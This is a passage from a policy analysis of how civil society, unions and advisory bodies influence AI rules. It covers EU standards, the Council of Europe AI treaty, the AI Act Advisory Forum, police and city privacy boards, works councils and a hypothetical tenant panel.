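In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had not made this process open or balanced enough. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their clients, open up the minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) requires the Commission to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court treated harmonised standards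 as part of EU law and found an overriding public interest in access to them.

The Commission had told the campaigners in January 2025 that it was not responsible for the content the standards bodies produced "or the way in which they produce it". Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry that September and wrote in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that this position seemed hard to reconcile with recent case law. In its reply, the Commission called the earlier quotation incomplete and recognised its "central role" before, during and after the drafting of standards. It also disclosed the number of its observers, the February review and its reasons for rejecting ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation with no seat in JTC 21 thus obtained much of the public evidence about how the committee works.

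The Commission resisted the demands. It said that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the court's ruling on access does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It also said that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from selling standards. It had no record of the experts' employers, since the online platform lists only the national body that appointed each person. It thought the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups were unsuitable, because they would shut out the companies that build AI systems.

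That last argument answers only part of the complaint. Unlike a rule against conflicts of interest, a rule requiring experts to disclose their employers would not exclude industry. In April 2026 Anjinho wrote that important questions about transparency remained and asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally require (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

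The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still stressed that procedures for writing measures so important to EU law should be transparent. She made several suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to press the standards bodies to be more open. Her office announced the result two days later under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

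Campaigners can fairly call the outcome of Anjinho's inquiry a partial success, but the Commission may decline the suggestions, and CEN and CENELEC were not the subject of the inquiry. The finding on participation also concerns the Commission's efforts, so Anjinho did not have to decide whether any consumer or worker had obtained a better standard as a result. Publishing the names of the experts' employers would settle the argument over who sits in JTC 21. The public would also need to see ETUC's June 2025 comments and the working group's answers to learn whether the comments changed anything.

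## Treaty observers and the AI Act Advisory Forum

Union and consumer experts in JTC 21 cannot vote, but they help to draft the standards. The civil society groups that observed the negotiation of the first binding international treaty on AI lost their role in drafting before the bargaining had properly begun. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024.

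### How observers lost the drafting

Between 2019 and 2021, a preparatory committee let outsiders help write its report. The Council of Europe's *Sub-Group drafting process* lists the digital rights groups Access Now and Homo Digitalis and the telecoms company Telefónica alongside governments as contributors to chapters. In 2022 a new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over to negotiate the treaty. Its 46 member states could vote, but observers could not. The observers included states such as the United States, Canada and Japan, as well as campaign groups, academics and companies.

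Hoxtell (2025) counts 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry in the Council of Europe's treaty talks. The study, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, is based partly on interviews with people involved. An organisation that the Council of Europe did not already recognise needed the consent of every member state to join the talks. Once admitted, its representatives could attend and speak at plenary meetings and send written comments.

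In September 2022 the United States proposed that a group made up only of potential parties to the treaty draft it. The International Chamber of Commerce, which attended as an observer, reports in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023) that Canada and the United Kingdom supported the proposal, and that the minutes presented it as agreed although the committee never formally approved it. According to the report, when the committee returned to the question in January 2023, Slovenia and Austria spoke up for outside expertise. The United Kingdom and the EU then suggested keeping the closed group, and the other countries accepted.

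The United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public, according to a Euractiv report quoted in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Earlier positions had leaked, and officials told Hoxtell that delegations would speak more freely in a closed group, which would also work faster. Diplomats often meet in private for such reasons, and the EU's trilogues are closed too. But the committee's terms of reference called for meaningful participation by civil society, and the preparatory committee had managed its work with outsiders present.

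The United States had no vote in the Council of Europe either, but it could sit in the drafting group as a potential signatory to the treaty. Campaign groups cannot sign treaties, so they could not qualify on that basis.

### What observers could still do

Observers received sections of the draft before each plenary and could respond in writing. They had little time to do so, and because the drafting group's documents were confidential, they could not easily consult their own members. Some repeated their written comments aloud in the plenary to make sure the delegations had noticed them. *Beyond Code* (2024), a student research project by Ki, Long and colleagues, draws on interviews with six representatives of civil society groups that had followed the treaty, the AI Act or both. The interviewees commonly described going from active participant to sidelined observer. Only six of the 17 groups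 the researchers approached agreed to an interview, but Hoxtell's account supports what the interviewees said.

The committee later made some allowance for observers. It scheduled the drafting group's session before the December 2023 plenary so that delegations outside the group could respond to its work. At that session, according to the Council of Europe's *8th Plenary Meeting* (2023), the drafters re-examined the first eight chapters in light of written comments, including those from observers. This shows that the drafters considered the comments, but not that they adopted any.

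### The demands and the drafts

The observers' two main demands were that negotiators cover the public and private sectors equally and reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence. They made these demands in an appeal published by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and signed by Access Now, AlgorithmWatch and CAIDP, among others. Groups also wanted bans on unacceptable uses and compulsory impact assessments.

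The table tracks these demands through the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), *Revised Zero Draft Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) and *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and through Hoxtell's account of the final treaty. The committee's chair issued the first two drafts before the closed group started work.

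| Demand | June 2022 | January 2023 | July 2023 | Final treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cover companies and public bodies equally | Both covered | Both covered | Neither named | Public bodies and companies acting for them; each state decides about other companies |
| No blanket exemption for national security | Only national defence exempt | Only national defence exempt | No exemption, but wide exceptions to the principles | National security exempt |
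| Ban unacceptable uses | Bans on social scoring and on public authorities' use of biometric identification | No listed bans; states must be able to impose them | No listed bans | No listed bans |
| Compulsory impact assessments | Required, with a common method | Guidance only | Required | Required, with a voluntary method |

The observers did worse after January 2023 on the two demands they cared about most. They also lost a right to request human review that had been in both early drafts. If software flagged a benefit claimant for investigation and the agency stopped her payments, the January draft would have let her ask for a human to review the decision. The July draft promised only "effective procedural guarantees".

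But the list of bans had been dropped before the closed group began work. Observers were present in January 2023 when the committee decided to keep the common method for impact assessments out of the treaty, as business observers had hoped. The chair had reduced the duty to carry out assessments to guidance that January, but the duty returned in July, when observers could only send comments. Hoxtell credits civil society with winning it, though the first draft had contained a stronger version, so the groups probably helped to restore the duty rather than invent it.

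Other gains were smaller. Officials told Hoxtell that civil society had influenced the treaty and, in particular, its explanatory report, which guides interpretation. One example is the report's passage on environmental impact assessments. The June 2022 draft of the treaty went further and included an article requiring states to ensure that AI systems were grounded in the need to protect the environment.

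The drafts are also a poor test of the exclusion because the first two were the chair's proposals, which no state had agreed to, and the July text still consisted largely of proposals that the committee had not discussed. Serious negotiation began only in spring 2023, because the European Commission had delayed it until EU governments gave the Commission a mandate. A chair's ambitious draft would probably have become weaker once 46 member states and several observer states began bargaining over it, whoever else was in the room.

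### Who could refuse to sign

States had their own reasons for the final wording, some of which predate the closed group. Respondents to a 2021 public consultation already disagreed about regulating companies. In written comments from September 2022, the United Kingdom, unlike a number of other delegations, did not ask for the treaty to cover the private sector.

American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI. Congress had not regulated companies' use of AI, and the Biden administration could not commit in a treaty to rules it had no power to impose at home. The dispute had deadlocked the talks by January 2024, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The United States and allies including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign if the treaty applied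 to companies.

The EU wanted the treaty to apply to companies unless a state opted out, but the United States succeeded in having it apply to companies only where a state opted in. The EU obtained a requirement that each state declare, when it ratifies, how it will deal with risks from private companies.

EU members held 27 of the 46 votes, and the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had also wanted the treaty to cover companies, so votes did not settle the matter. EU officials gave way partly because the AI Act would bind companies in Europe anyway, and they preferred more signatures to stricter wording.

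On national security, civil society was this time on the same side as the United States, which had proposed shutting it out of the drafting. According to Hoxtell, the United States wanted the treaty to cover national security so that governments that disregard human rights, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on their security services. The Commission had no mandate to agree, since EU governments had insisted on exempting national security from the AI Act. The Americans conceded, and civil society got only a clause stating that exempt activities are understood to be "consistent with applicable international law", including human rights obligations that states already had.

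Each of the observers' main demands had a powerful supporter, and each failed because another government the negotiators wanted in the treaty would not accept it. Observers in the drafting room could not have given the Commission a new mandate or the American delegation new powers from Congress. They might have improved narrower provisions, such as the right to human review, where no government is known to have made the wording a condition of signing.

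Companies did well and campaigners did badly, though the closed drafting group excluded both. Companies wanted a treaty of general principles, consistent with existing frameworks and without new direct obligations for them, and they largely got it. Hoxtell found that they gave little input because they realised early on that the treaty would cause them few problems, and that fewer of them attended plenaries after the July 2023 draft. Some of Ki and colleagues' interviewees instead blamed private sector influence for weakening the text.

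The concession on companies may also have achieved less than negotiators hoped. The United States signed the treaty in September 2024, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the Trump administration will ratify it, and a state that only signs is not bound by its provisions. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom have signed too, so the compromise did widen the treaty's reach on paper.

Civil society may get another chance once the treaty is in force, when a Conference of the Parties will review how states apply it. States have yet to write that body's rules, including those on who may attend. The committee's successor has admitted 24 of the former civil society observers, according to a Council of Europe (2026) meeting report. New applicants must first have a hearing before the full committee.

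### The Advisory Forum's powers and members

The Advisory Forum is a permanent EU body that gives the Commission and the AI Board, which represents national governments, outside advice on the AI Act. Article 67 of the Act is its legal basis, and the European Commission's *Article 67* summarises the aim as balancing commercial and non-commercial interests among its members. Unlike the treaty observers, its members advise on a law that already exists, so they may influence guidelines, templates and enforcement priorities but cannot reopen the exemption for national security.

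According to the article's text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the forum may give written advice, such as opinions and recommendations, when the Board or the Commission asks for it. The article gives the forum no express right to issue an opinion unasked, and it does not require the Commission to follow an opinion or explain why it rejected one. A forum member therefore has a weaker claim to a reply than someone who sends a significant comment on a proposed American regulation.

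The Commission appointed 174 members to the Advisory Forum on 1 June 2026 from more than 700 applications. They come from civil society, universities and industry, including small firms and start-ups, and serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew once. The five permanent members are the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2026), the cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The organisations that write the technical standards therefore have a guaranteed place, while a union or disability group has to apply and can serve for at most four years.

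A forum of this size can do little in plenary, and the Act requires only two meetings a year. If a six-hour plenary were divided equally among the appointed members, each would have about two minutes to speak. Sub-groups will probably do most of the work, which would favour organisations that can pay staff to take part, as happens in standards committees.

### The forum's record so far

The forum first met on 19 June 2026. At its second meeting, in Brussels on 16 November, members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs for two years, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells predictive analytics software, represents commercial ones. CDT had protested against the third draft of the code of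 practice, so one of the Commission's critics now helps to lead its advisory body. The two sides have equal standing as co-chairs, but if an opinion needs the support of both, the forum may leave out whatever companies oppose.

The AI Office presented possible topics on which it wants advice, and the forum's members discussed either AI companions or AI agents in small groups before reporting back. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum's leaders met the AI Board two days later. Neither the Commission nor Uuk reports any opinion or recommendation from the forum so far. After two meetings, it is too early to judge whether its advice changes anything.

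An early test could come from the fundamental rights impact assessment. Negotiators removed the duty to consult affected people from the clause that requires it. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for these assessments, which the AI Office developed with input from FRA. Anyone may comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, so a question about whether they consulted the people their system affects would at least put the answer on record.

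If the forum asked for such a question and the Commission added it, researchers would still need to trace where the idea came from, because campaign groups can make the same suggestion through the ordinary consultation, and FRA contributed to the template before the consultation opened.

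## Committees inside cities, police forces and workplaces

The AI Act Advisory Forum advises on rules for the whole EU. A police ethics committee or a city privacy board usually faces a smaller question, such as whether one police force may use one program, so its influence should be easier to see. Like the forum, these local bodies can only advise. In German workplaces, an employer often needs the agreement of elected staff representatives before it can introduce AI software.

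### A police ethics committee

West Midlands Police, whose area includes Birmingham, England, set up a Data Analytics Lab in 2018 to build tools that analyse and forecast crime. In 2019 the office of the Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, created a data ethics committee to review the lab's projects. *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee of academics, lay members and representatives of the police and the commissioner that meets every three months. It can advise the force to approve a project, approve it with minor or major amendments, or reject it. It can also ask for more information or advise changing a policy already in use. The chief constable then decides, and the committee has no budget or powers of its own.

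In 2020 the West Midlands police ethics committee reviewed a national model for detecting modern slavery, whose developers had stated that there were "no plans" to share its output with immigration authorities. The committee pointed out that this was not a commitment, which matters to a trafficking victim who fears deportation. The developers replied in writing that they had meant to make clear that the model was a police tool (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee*, 2020). According to later minutes, the committee advised the force to proceed with a patrol-planning project after minor amendments, and asked it to keep consulting staff about a system that might feed officers' details into performance management (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2023).

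The clearest claims of influence come from the *West Midlands Police Data, Technology and Operational Ethics Panel Annual Report 2024/25*, written under the committee's new name. The force wanted an AI chatbot to answer 101, the police non-emergency number. After panel members raised concerns, the force told callers that they were not speaking to a real person and let them bypass the bot to reach one. The panel also wanted the force to reserve its video evidence search software for serious crimes, and believes its concerns contributed to the policy on using it. It asked the developers of an algorithm that estimates the risk of serious crime in stalking cases to do further work and return.

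These changes are specific, but the panel chose the examples itself, and a force running a telephone line has its own reasons to let callers reach a human. The annual report does not give the number of projects the panel approved, amended or rejected. Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible*, a summary of the 2024 evaluation, states that the committee's advice directly influenced the force's tools. But Marion Oswald, who led the evaluation, had chaired the committee since it began. Her team interviewed ten committee members, six people from the police and the lab, and ten community representatives. It selected six projects for technical inspection, but only two had live dashboards, and the researchers could not see one of those because it was confidential. Much of the evidence therefore comes from people who gave the advice or received it.

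Counting the tools that never came into use would not show whether the committee made a difference either, because some projects stopped for unrelated reasons. West Midlands Police disclosed in December 2025 that four machine learning models were in use. In July 2020 the lab dropped a project that its own staff had come to doubt, and the minutes published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020) record that the committee had no need to advise. The lab's staff may have been more critical because they expected questions, but nobody can measure that from the minutes.

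People the software might score have no guaranteed seat on the committee. Oswald and colleagues concluded that such a committee succeeds only if its members include genuine representatives of the community. The two new members named in the panel's 2024–25 report are a chief executive and a head of policy.

### New York City's task force

A law passed in 2017 set up a New York City task force to make general recommendations on automated decision systems, the software that city agencies use to make or support decisions. Its members included academics and technologists, and it published its report in November 2019 (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019).

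The members first needed to know which systems the agencies already used, but they never obtained even basic information about them, according to members and observers quoted in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). Part of the problem was that the law exempted information that would compromise public safety or reveal proprietary details, which could cover much of what the police and software vendors hold.

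Meredith Whittaker, a task force member and co-founder of the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, told WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* that the report "could have been written without a task force convened". She thought its main proposal was an office with very little authority. A shadow report by the AI Now Institute (2019) called the public record of the process insufficient. The city defended the task force, according to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, and the official report concluded that there were no quick answers, even on how to define the systems. Some of the difficulty was real, since a broad definition could include a simple spreadsheet. But the task force had no particular system to approve or reject, so the West Midlands committee had a better chance of changing something, even though it had no more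 formal power.

### Privacy boards in Oakland and San Diego

Oakland, California, has had a Privacy Advisory Commission since 2016. Its nine members are volunteers, and seven of them represent the city council's districts. A city department that wants new surveillance technology must bring the commission a proposed policy for using it. The commission makes a recommendation, and the council decides.

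The commission has a strong record of writing rules. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) reports that the commission drafted a policy, adopted by the council, requiring police to get a warrant before using devices that trick mobile phones into revealing their location. Its investigation of a 2017 immigration raid uncovered a little-known agreement with federal immigration officers, which the council later ended. The commission also spent 18 months developing the city's surveillance ordinance, which the council passed unanimously in May 2018, according to the City of Oakland's *PAC Surveillance Technology Ordinance approved by City Council* (2018).

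One change can be traced from proposal to law. Two commissioners put proposed bans on predictive policing and biometric surveillance on the July agenda of the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2020), and both bans appear in the Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021). Few of the advisers and observers in earlier cases could cite anything as clear. However, according to *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* (2022), a fact sheet that urged Portland to copy the model, no department had proposed using facial recognition when Oakland banned it earlier, so no department had to give it up.

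Police already relied on automated licence plate readers, cameras that log passing vehicles in a searchable database. On these, the boards in Oakland and San Diego repeatedly advised against the police and lost:

| City and date | Board's advice | Council's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Diego, June 2023 | Reject the cameras | Approved them |
| Oakland, February 2021 | Suspend use for two years | A committee told police to supply missing records instead |
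| Oakland, October 2025 | Reject an expanded system, by 4 votes to 2 | Approved it 7–1, with extra safeguards |
| San Diego, November 2025 | Stop using them until police made changes | Approved continued use |

Oakland's commission called for the suspension in 2021 because the police had not produced annual audits or handed over records that the chair, Brian Hofer, had been requesting since 2019. The department had told Hofer to file a public records request, as any resident could. Records it did release showed that the FBI had unrestricted access to the scans and that the police had kept data for two years, although their own policy allowed six months. Hofer sued the city in September 2021 as an individual, under a clause in the ordinance that lets anyone sue. After six years on the commission, he doubted that the model could work without an inspector general whose staff could inspect the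 data directly.

The 2025 plan covered 290 plate readers from the company Flock Safety and 40 new cameras that officers could steer remotely. Local News Matters reports that councillors added limits on sharing data with other states and five independent audits over two years. The commission had objected on privacy grounds and may deserve some of the credit, but many of the 145 people who spoke at the meeting had raised the same worries. In August 2026 a local reporter said in Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026) that officials had still not signed the contract, and that the delay was holding up the new cameras. He did not know why they hadn't signed, though one theory was that the city was waiting for the outcome of a lawsuit.

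According to the fact sheet, seven Californian ordinances of this type had led to one permanent rejection and no order to stop using existing equipment as of January 2022. Councils had sent several proposals back, and most had passed with amendments. The low number of rejections may understate the boards' influence if departments dropped ideas they expected to fail. But it fits the results in the table, where the boards sometimes obtained conditions but never a refusal.

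### How San Diego switched off its cameras

San Diego's council created a privacy board in 2022 to review every surveillance technology in the city and advise on its use (KPBS, *San Diego City Council creates privacy board to oversee surveillance technologies*, 2022). The board had more than 300 technologies to review, according to StateScoop, and the council had to extend the deadline to September 2026. In July 2026, the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026) still listed 24 technologies.

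The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board took a harder position on plate readers at its meeting on 5 November 2025. Its draft *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) would have approved the cameras on condition that police revised their annual report on them. After a long discussion, members voted unanimously to recommend that police stop using the cameras until they had made the revisions, according to the board's minutes (2026). A week later, a council committee voted unanimously to disregard the advice. In December the full council approved all 54 of the police department's surveillance policies, 52 of them unanimously. The policies on plate readers and camera-equipped streetlights passed by 5–3 and 6–2 respectively, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). Police credited the plate readers with helping in more than 600 investigations,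 and no councillor disputed that they worked.

Eleven months later the council voted seven to none to end the programme, with two members absent. An attempt to end it had failed in June. *San Diego Just Became the Largest City in America to Shut Down* (McWhinney, 2026) describes how councillors changed sides. Stephen Whitburn switched in October, citing immigrants' fear that federal agents would use the data. Raul Campillo followed in November, after news that police had used the system to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim. A misidentification had also put an innocent man in jail for a month, and the American Civil Liberties Union had sued the city in September. None of the councillors whose reasons McWhinney reports mentioned the board's advice.

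An earlier dispute in the same city also suggests that the board was not decisive. San Diego had installed about 3,000 streetlights with cameras, and privacy and civil rights groups forced the city to switch the system off in 2020, two years before the board existed. The coalition formed in that campaign also led the fight against the new cameras, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a *San Diego Union-Tribune* article reposted by PANA, a coalition member that works with immigrants.

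The ordinance behind the board did help, because it makes the council reconsider each technology every year. Councillors ended the programme at that annual review, which the council president brought forward from December. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a repost of a KPBS report, adds that the mayor had promised not to use his veto. Opponents therefore only had to win a vote that was already due, without first persuading the council to reopen a settled question.

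### Works councils

In Germany, employees can elect a works council in any private workplace with at least five permanent staff. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so the right covers much ordinary office software. A German company would have to negotiate with its works council over software similar to the West Midlands system linked to performance management, where the committee could only recommend that police consult staff.

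If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides. A works council can therefore stop an employer from acting alone, but it cannot permanently block the software. Since 2021 the Act has also treated an outside expert as necessary when a works council has to assess AI, and the employer pays for this help, which Hofer and the other Oakland commissioners did not have.

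In Hamburg, an employer let staff use ChatGPT through a web browser with private accounts, and its group works council asked the labour court to stop this. The court refused in January 2024 because the employer could not see what employees did in their accounts and so could not monitor them. A works council's power over software may therefore depend on whether it can monitor staff, for example by recording keystrokes, rather than on how much it changes their jobs.

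In case studies from Germany and Norway, Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady (*Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services*) found that worker representatives used co-determination rights and data protection law to negotiate limits on how managers monitored staff. This is good evidence that these rights can change how an employer uses software, although case studies cannot show how often they do.

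Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019) found in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* that German workplaces with works councils had, on average, less digital technology than similar workplaces without them. But where many employees did physically demanding work, works councils were associated with more digital technology. If the councils caused this pattern, they were selective, accepting technology where it could spare workers physical strain. The comparison cannot prove that they did, because workplaces with councils may differ in ways the data did not capture.

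### A union contract

American unions have no general right to approve software, so they have to bargain for one. In May 2023, the Writers Guild of America, the union of film and television writers, published its demands that AI not write or rewrite scripts, that studios not use AI output as source material, and that nobody train AI on work covered by the contract. The guild reported that the studios rejected the demands and offered annual meetings to discuss technology instead.

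The studios had thus offered the writers an advisory seat. The writers went on strike for 148 days, and actors joined them in July. Under the September agreement, AI output does not count as literary or source material, and studios cannot require writers to use AI. The writers did not win the ban on AI training they had sought, but the agreement reserves their right to argue that such training is unlawful. They won roughly two of their three demands. The studios had first refused all three, so the strike is the obvious explanation for most of the change. Annual meetings might also have produced something, but the studios had shown no sign of conceding these points without pressure.

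### Whether a minority vote is enough

The writers had no vote on the studios' decisions, and a works council bargains as a separate body. Many proposals for AI committees would instead give affected people one or two votes among many. The best evidence on holding a minority of the votes comes from outside AI.

*Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) examines a change in German company law. Stock corporations had to give workers' representatives a third of the seats on their supervisory boards. In August 1994 the legislature abolished this duty for new corporations below a certain size but kept it for existing ones. The paper compares companies founded shortly before and shortly after the change, which were otherwise much alike. The workers' seats had no effect on wages or on labour's share of income. If anything, companies with worker representatives invested more. The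 finding does not rule out influence on other things workers care about, such as monitoring or scheduling. But it suggests that shareholders' representatives, who held the other two-thirds of the votes, did not have to concede much on pay, where interests conflicted most.

*Voice at Work*, by Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, examined a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils. Productivity rose slightly, and job quality improved little, if at all. Interviews and surveys indicated that the representatives helped pass information between staff and managers but did little to increase workers' power. This supports the information view, though workers gained little from the higher productivity.

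Research ethics boards are a closer parallel, because they approve or reject individual projects. American boards that review experiments on people must include at least one member who is not a scientist and one with no other connection to the institution, though one person may fill both roles. A board normally cannot approve a study at a meeting unless a non-scientist is present, but the others can outvote that member. For *The Participation of Community Members on Medical Institutional Review Boards*, Lidz and colleagues (2012) recorded meetings at American academic medical centres and found that community members took a smaller part in reviewing studies than other members did. The recordings are better evidence of who spoke and about what than of whether a community member's question made a study safer.

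Comparisons between advisory committees and committees with a veto can mislead if they ignore who controls the veto. A research ethics board can stop a project, but its lay members cannot do so alone. In a works council, only members elected by staff decide whether to consent.

### Institutions that choose to share power

Groups and places that have committees with formal power already differ from those that don't. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California* reports that the first six Californian cities and counties to adopt surveillance ordinances did so unanimously, so their councils probably already wanted tighter control of police technology. If those councils later amended many proposals, some of the amendments would have happened without a board. Fewer than a tenth of eligible German workplaces have a works council, and these tend to be large. The writers were able to win contract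 clauses because their union was already strong enough to stop production.

The bias can also run the other way. Oakland created its commission after a public fight over a citywide surveillance centre, and San Diego created its board after the fight over streetlights. Boards created this way inherit the most contentious technologies, so their advice looks less effective than it would on routine purchases. In the fact sheet, Oakland's parking and mobility manager credits the commission's endorsement with helping proposals pass the council unanimously.

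The German and Finnish studies largely avoid the problem because a date or a company's size determined which firms had to seat workers. A comparable test for AI would need a law that required some employers or cities, but not similar ones, to get a committee's consent. Without such a law, a simple comparison of committees that have a veto with advisory ones would attribute to the committees some of the effects of the goodwill or bargaining power that created them.

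## What makes participation substantive

Participation is substantive if it could have changed the text and the record shows that the decision-makers weighed it. A union may change a clause by persuading an official in private and leave no record of it, or it may receive a long written reply when it had no chance of changing anything.

### Six tests for a new process

The cases from councils, committees and treaty talks suggest six tests, none of which holds without exception.

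| Test | A case that supports it | A case that limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the group speak before officials fix the main choices? | Members of Oakland's privacy commission proposed two bans, and the council adopted both | Campaigners had no part in drafting the AI Omnibus, yet most of the registration duty survived |
| Can it read the actual draft? | Negotiators cut the duty to consult affected people from the AI Act while campaigners could not see the text | Californian consumer groups read the May 2025 text, objected in detail and gained nothing |
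| Must the rule-maker answer with reasons? | The US Supreme Court suspended an EPA plan because the agency had probably not answered one objection | Two US departments invited comments on a rule already in force, changed nothing and won in court |
| Can it block the decision, by vote, veto or lawsuit? | Worker representatives in Germany and Norway used legal rights to limit how managers monitored staff | Workers with a third of the seats on German company boards did not gain higher wages |
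| Does it have the money and time to take part? | SBS, the best funded of the four Annex III organisations, convenes the group that wrote the first AI Act standard | ANEC had funding and evidence from burns hospitals, and still could not get safer limits for appliances |
| Does it have an ally who holds a vote? | Parliament put the fundamental rights impact assessment into its version of the AI Act, and a weaker one became law | The EU held 27 of 46 votes in the treaty talks and wanted companies covered, but gave way |

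These conditions matter in different situations, so counting how many a process meets would be misleading. A group that arrives early, reads the draft and can afford to attend is well placed to supply information, which is often enough when the drafters have no strong reason to refuse. When a clause would take money or discretion away from a powerful participant, the group also needs a way to block the decision or an ally who can. A duty to give reasons helps most where a court or legislature will read them.

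Most of the tests need only public documents. A reader can check timing by comparing the date of the first invitation with the date officials first published the rule's scope. A real answer to a comment identifies the point raised and either the clause it changed or the reason for rejecting it. Colombia's ministry could not provide this for its AI roadmap. The test for allies is whether they sit in the body that votes last, because an ally in the body that votes first may have to trade the clause away, as Parliament did in the AI Act's trilogue. Money is harder to check, but a rough substitute is whether the person in the seat is there as part of a paid job.

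### Two tenants on a city panel

Suppose a city wants rules for software that scores rental applicants. Its housing department sets up a panel with nine voting members, of whom four come from landlords' associations and screening companies, three are city officials and two are academics. The department also chooses two tenants, unpaid, who may attend and speak but not vote. Before the first meeting, it decides that the rules will cover only software that rejects applicants without a person looking at the case. The department will adopt whatever draft the panel approves.

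The tenants want applicants to be able to correct mistakes, such as an eviction record that belongs to someone with the same name. They also want the rules to cover scores that a letting agent merely consults.

The process passes one test, since the tenants see every draft. It fails on timing, reasons, blocking power and money, and whether the tenants have an ally depends on the academics and officials. The tenants will probably win the right to correct mistakes, because corrections cost little and landlords do not want to lose a good tenant over somebody else's record. They will probably fail to widen the rule's scope, because the department has settled it and a wider rule would cost landlords and vendors money.

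Paying the tenants would help them gather examples and keep attending, but it would not change the landlords' reasons to refuse. Written reasons would put the refusal on record, which is useful if a councillor or a judge later takes an interest.

Giving the two tenant members votes would help them less than one might expect. Without their votes, a proposal needs five of nine, so the tenants must persuade five other members. With their votes, it needs six of eleven, so they must persuade four. Their votes therefore decide the outcome only when exactly four of the other nine members agree with them. If each of the nine had an even chance of agreeing, independently of the rest, that would happen about a quarter of the time. If each had a one-in-five chance, which seems more realistic for a rule that costs landlords money, it would happen about 7% of the time.

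A veto over the rules would do little for the tenants here, because if they blocked a weak draft, landlords would keep using the software with no rules at all. Unlike British creators, rejected applicants have no existing law to fall back on.

Requiring the tenants' consent to the use of the software, rather than to the text of the rules, would change the result most. No landlord could use a product that scores applicants until the tenants' representatives had agreed to terms for it. If the talks failed, a neutral arbitrator would decide. German works councils have roughly this power over software that can monitor staff. Delay would then hurt the landlords and vendors, giving them a reason to offer the wider scope. The requirement would have to cover every product that scores applicants, or companies would redesign theirs to fall outside it.

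The tenants could still lose before the arbitrator, and few city councils would hand over so much power. A weaker version, closer to San Diego's ordinance, would make permission to use the software expire each year unless the council renewed it. The tenants would still need a majority of councillors, but they would not first have to get the subject onto the agenda.

### Who holds the seats

None of these changes would fix one flaw in the invented panel. Its two members are tenants, so landlords have already accepted them. The software most harms applicants who were refused, some of whom have no tenancy. A tenants' association has the same problem, because its members mostly care about rent and repairs in homes they already have.

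Officials who choose the members can make this worse even when they act in good faith. They know the tenants who have worked with them and found them reasonable, and they are less likely to know, or want, someone who is suing the city.

Funded organisations also have interests of their own. ANEC and BEUC, two consumer organisations, receive money from the EU. When they ask for more public funding so that organisations like theirs can attend more committees, they may well be right, given how few experts such bodies have. But their own budgets could also grow as a result, and consumers might have put something else first.

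Elections would give the members a reason to answer to the people they represent. Elections work in a German company because everyone knows who the staff are and the staff can vote a representative out. Rejected applicants are scattered and mostly unknown to one another. The city could require every refusal letter to include an invitation to stand or vote, but turnout might be very low.

### Selection by lot

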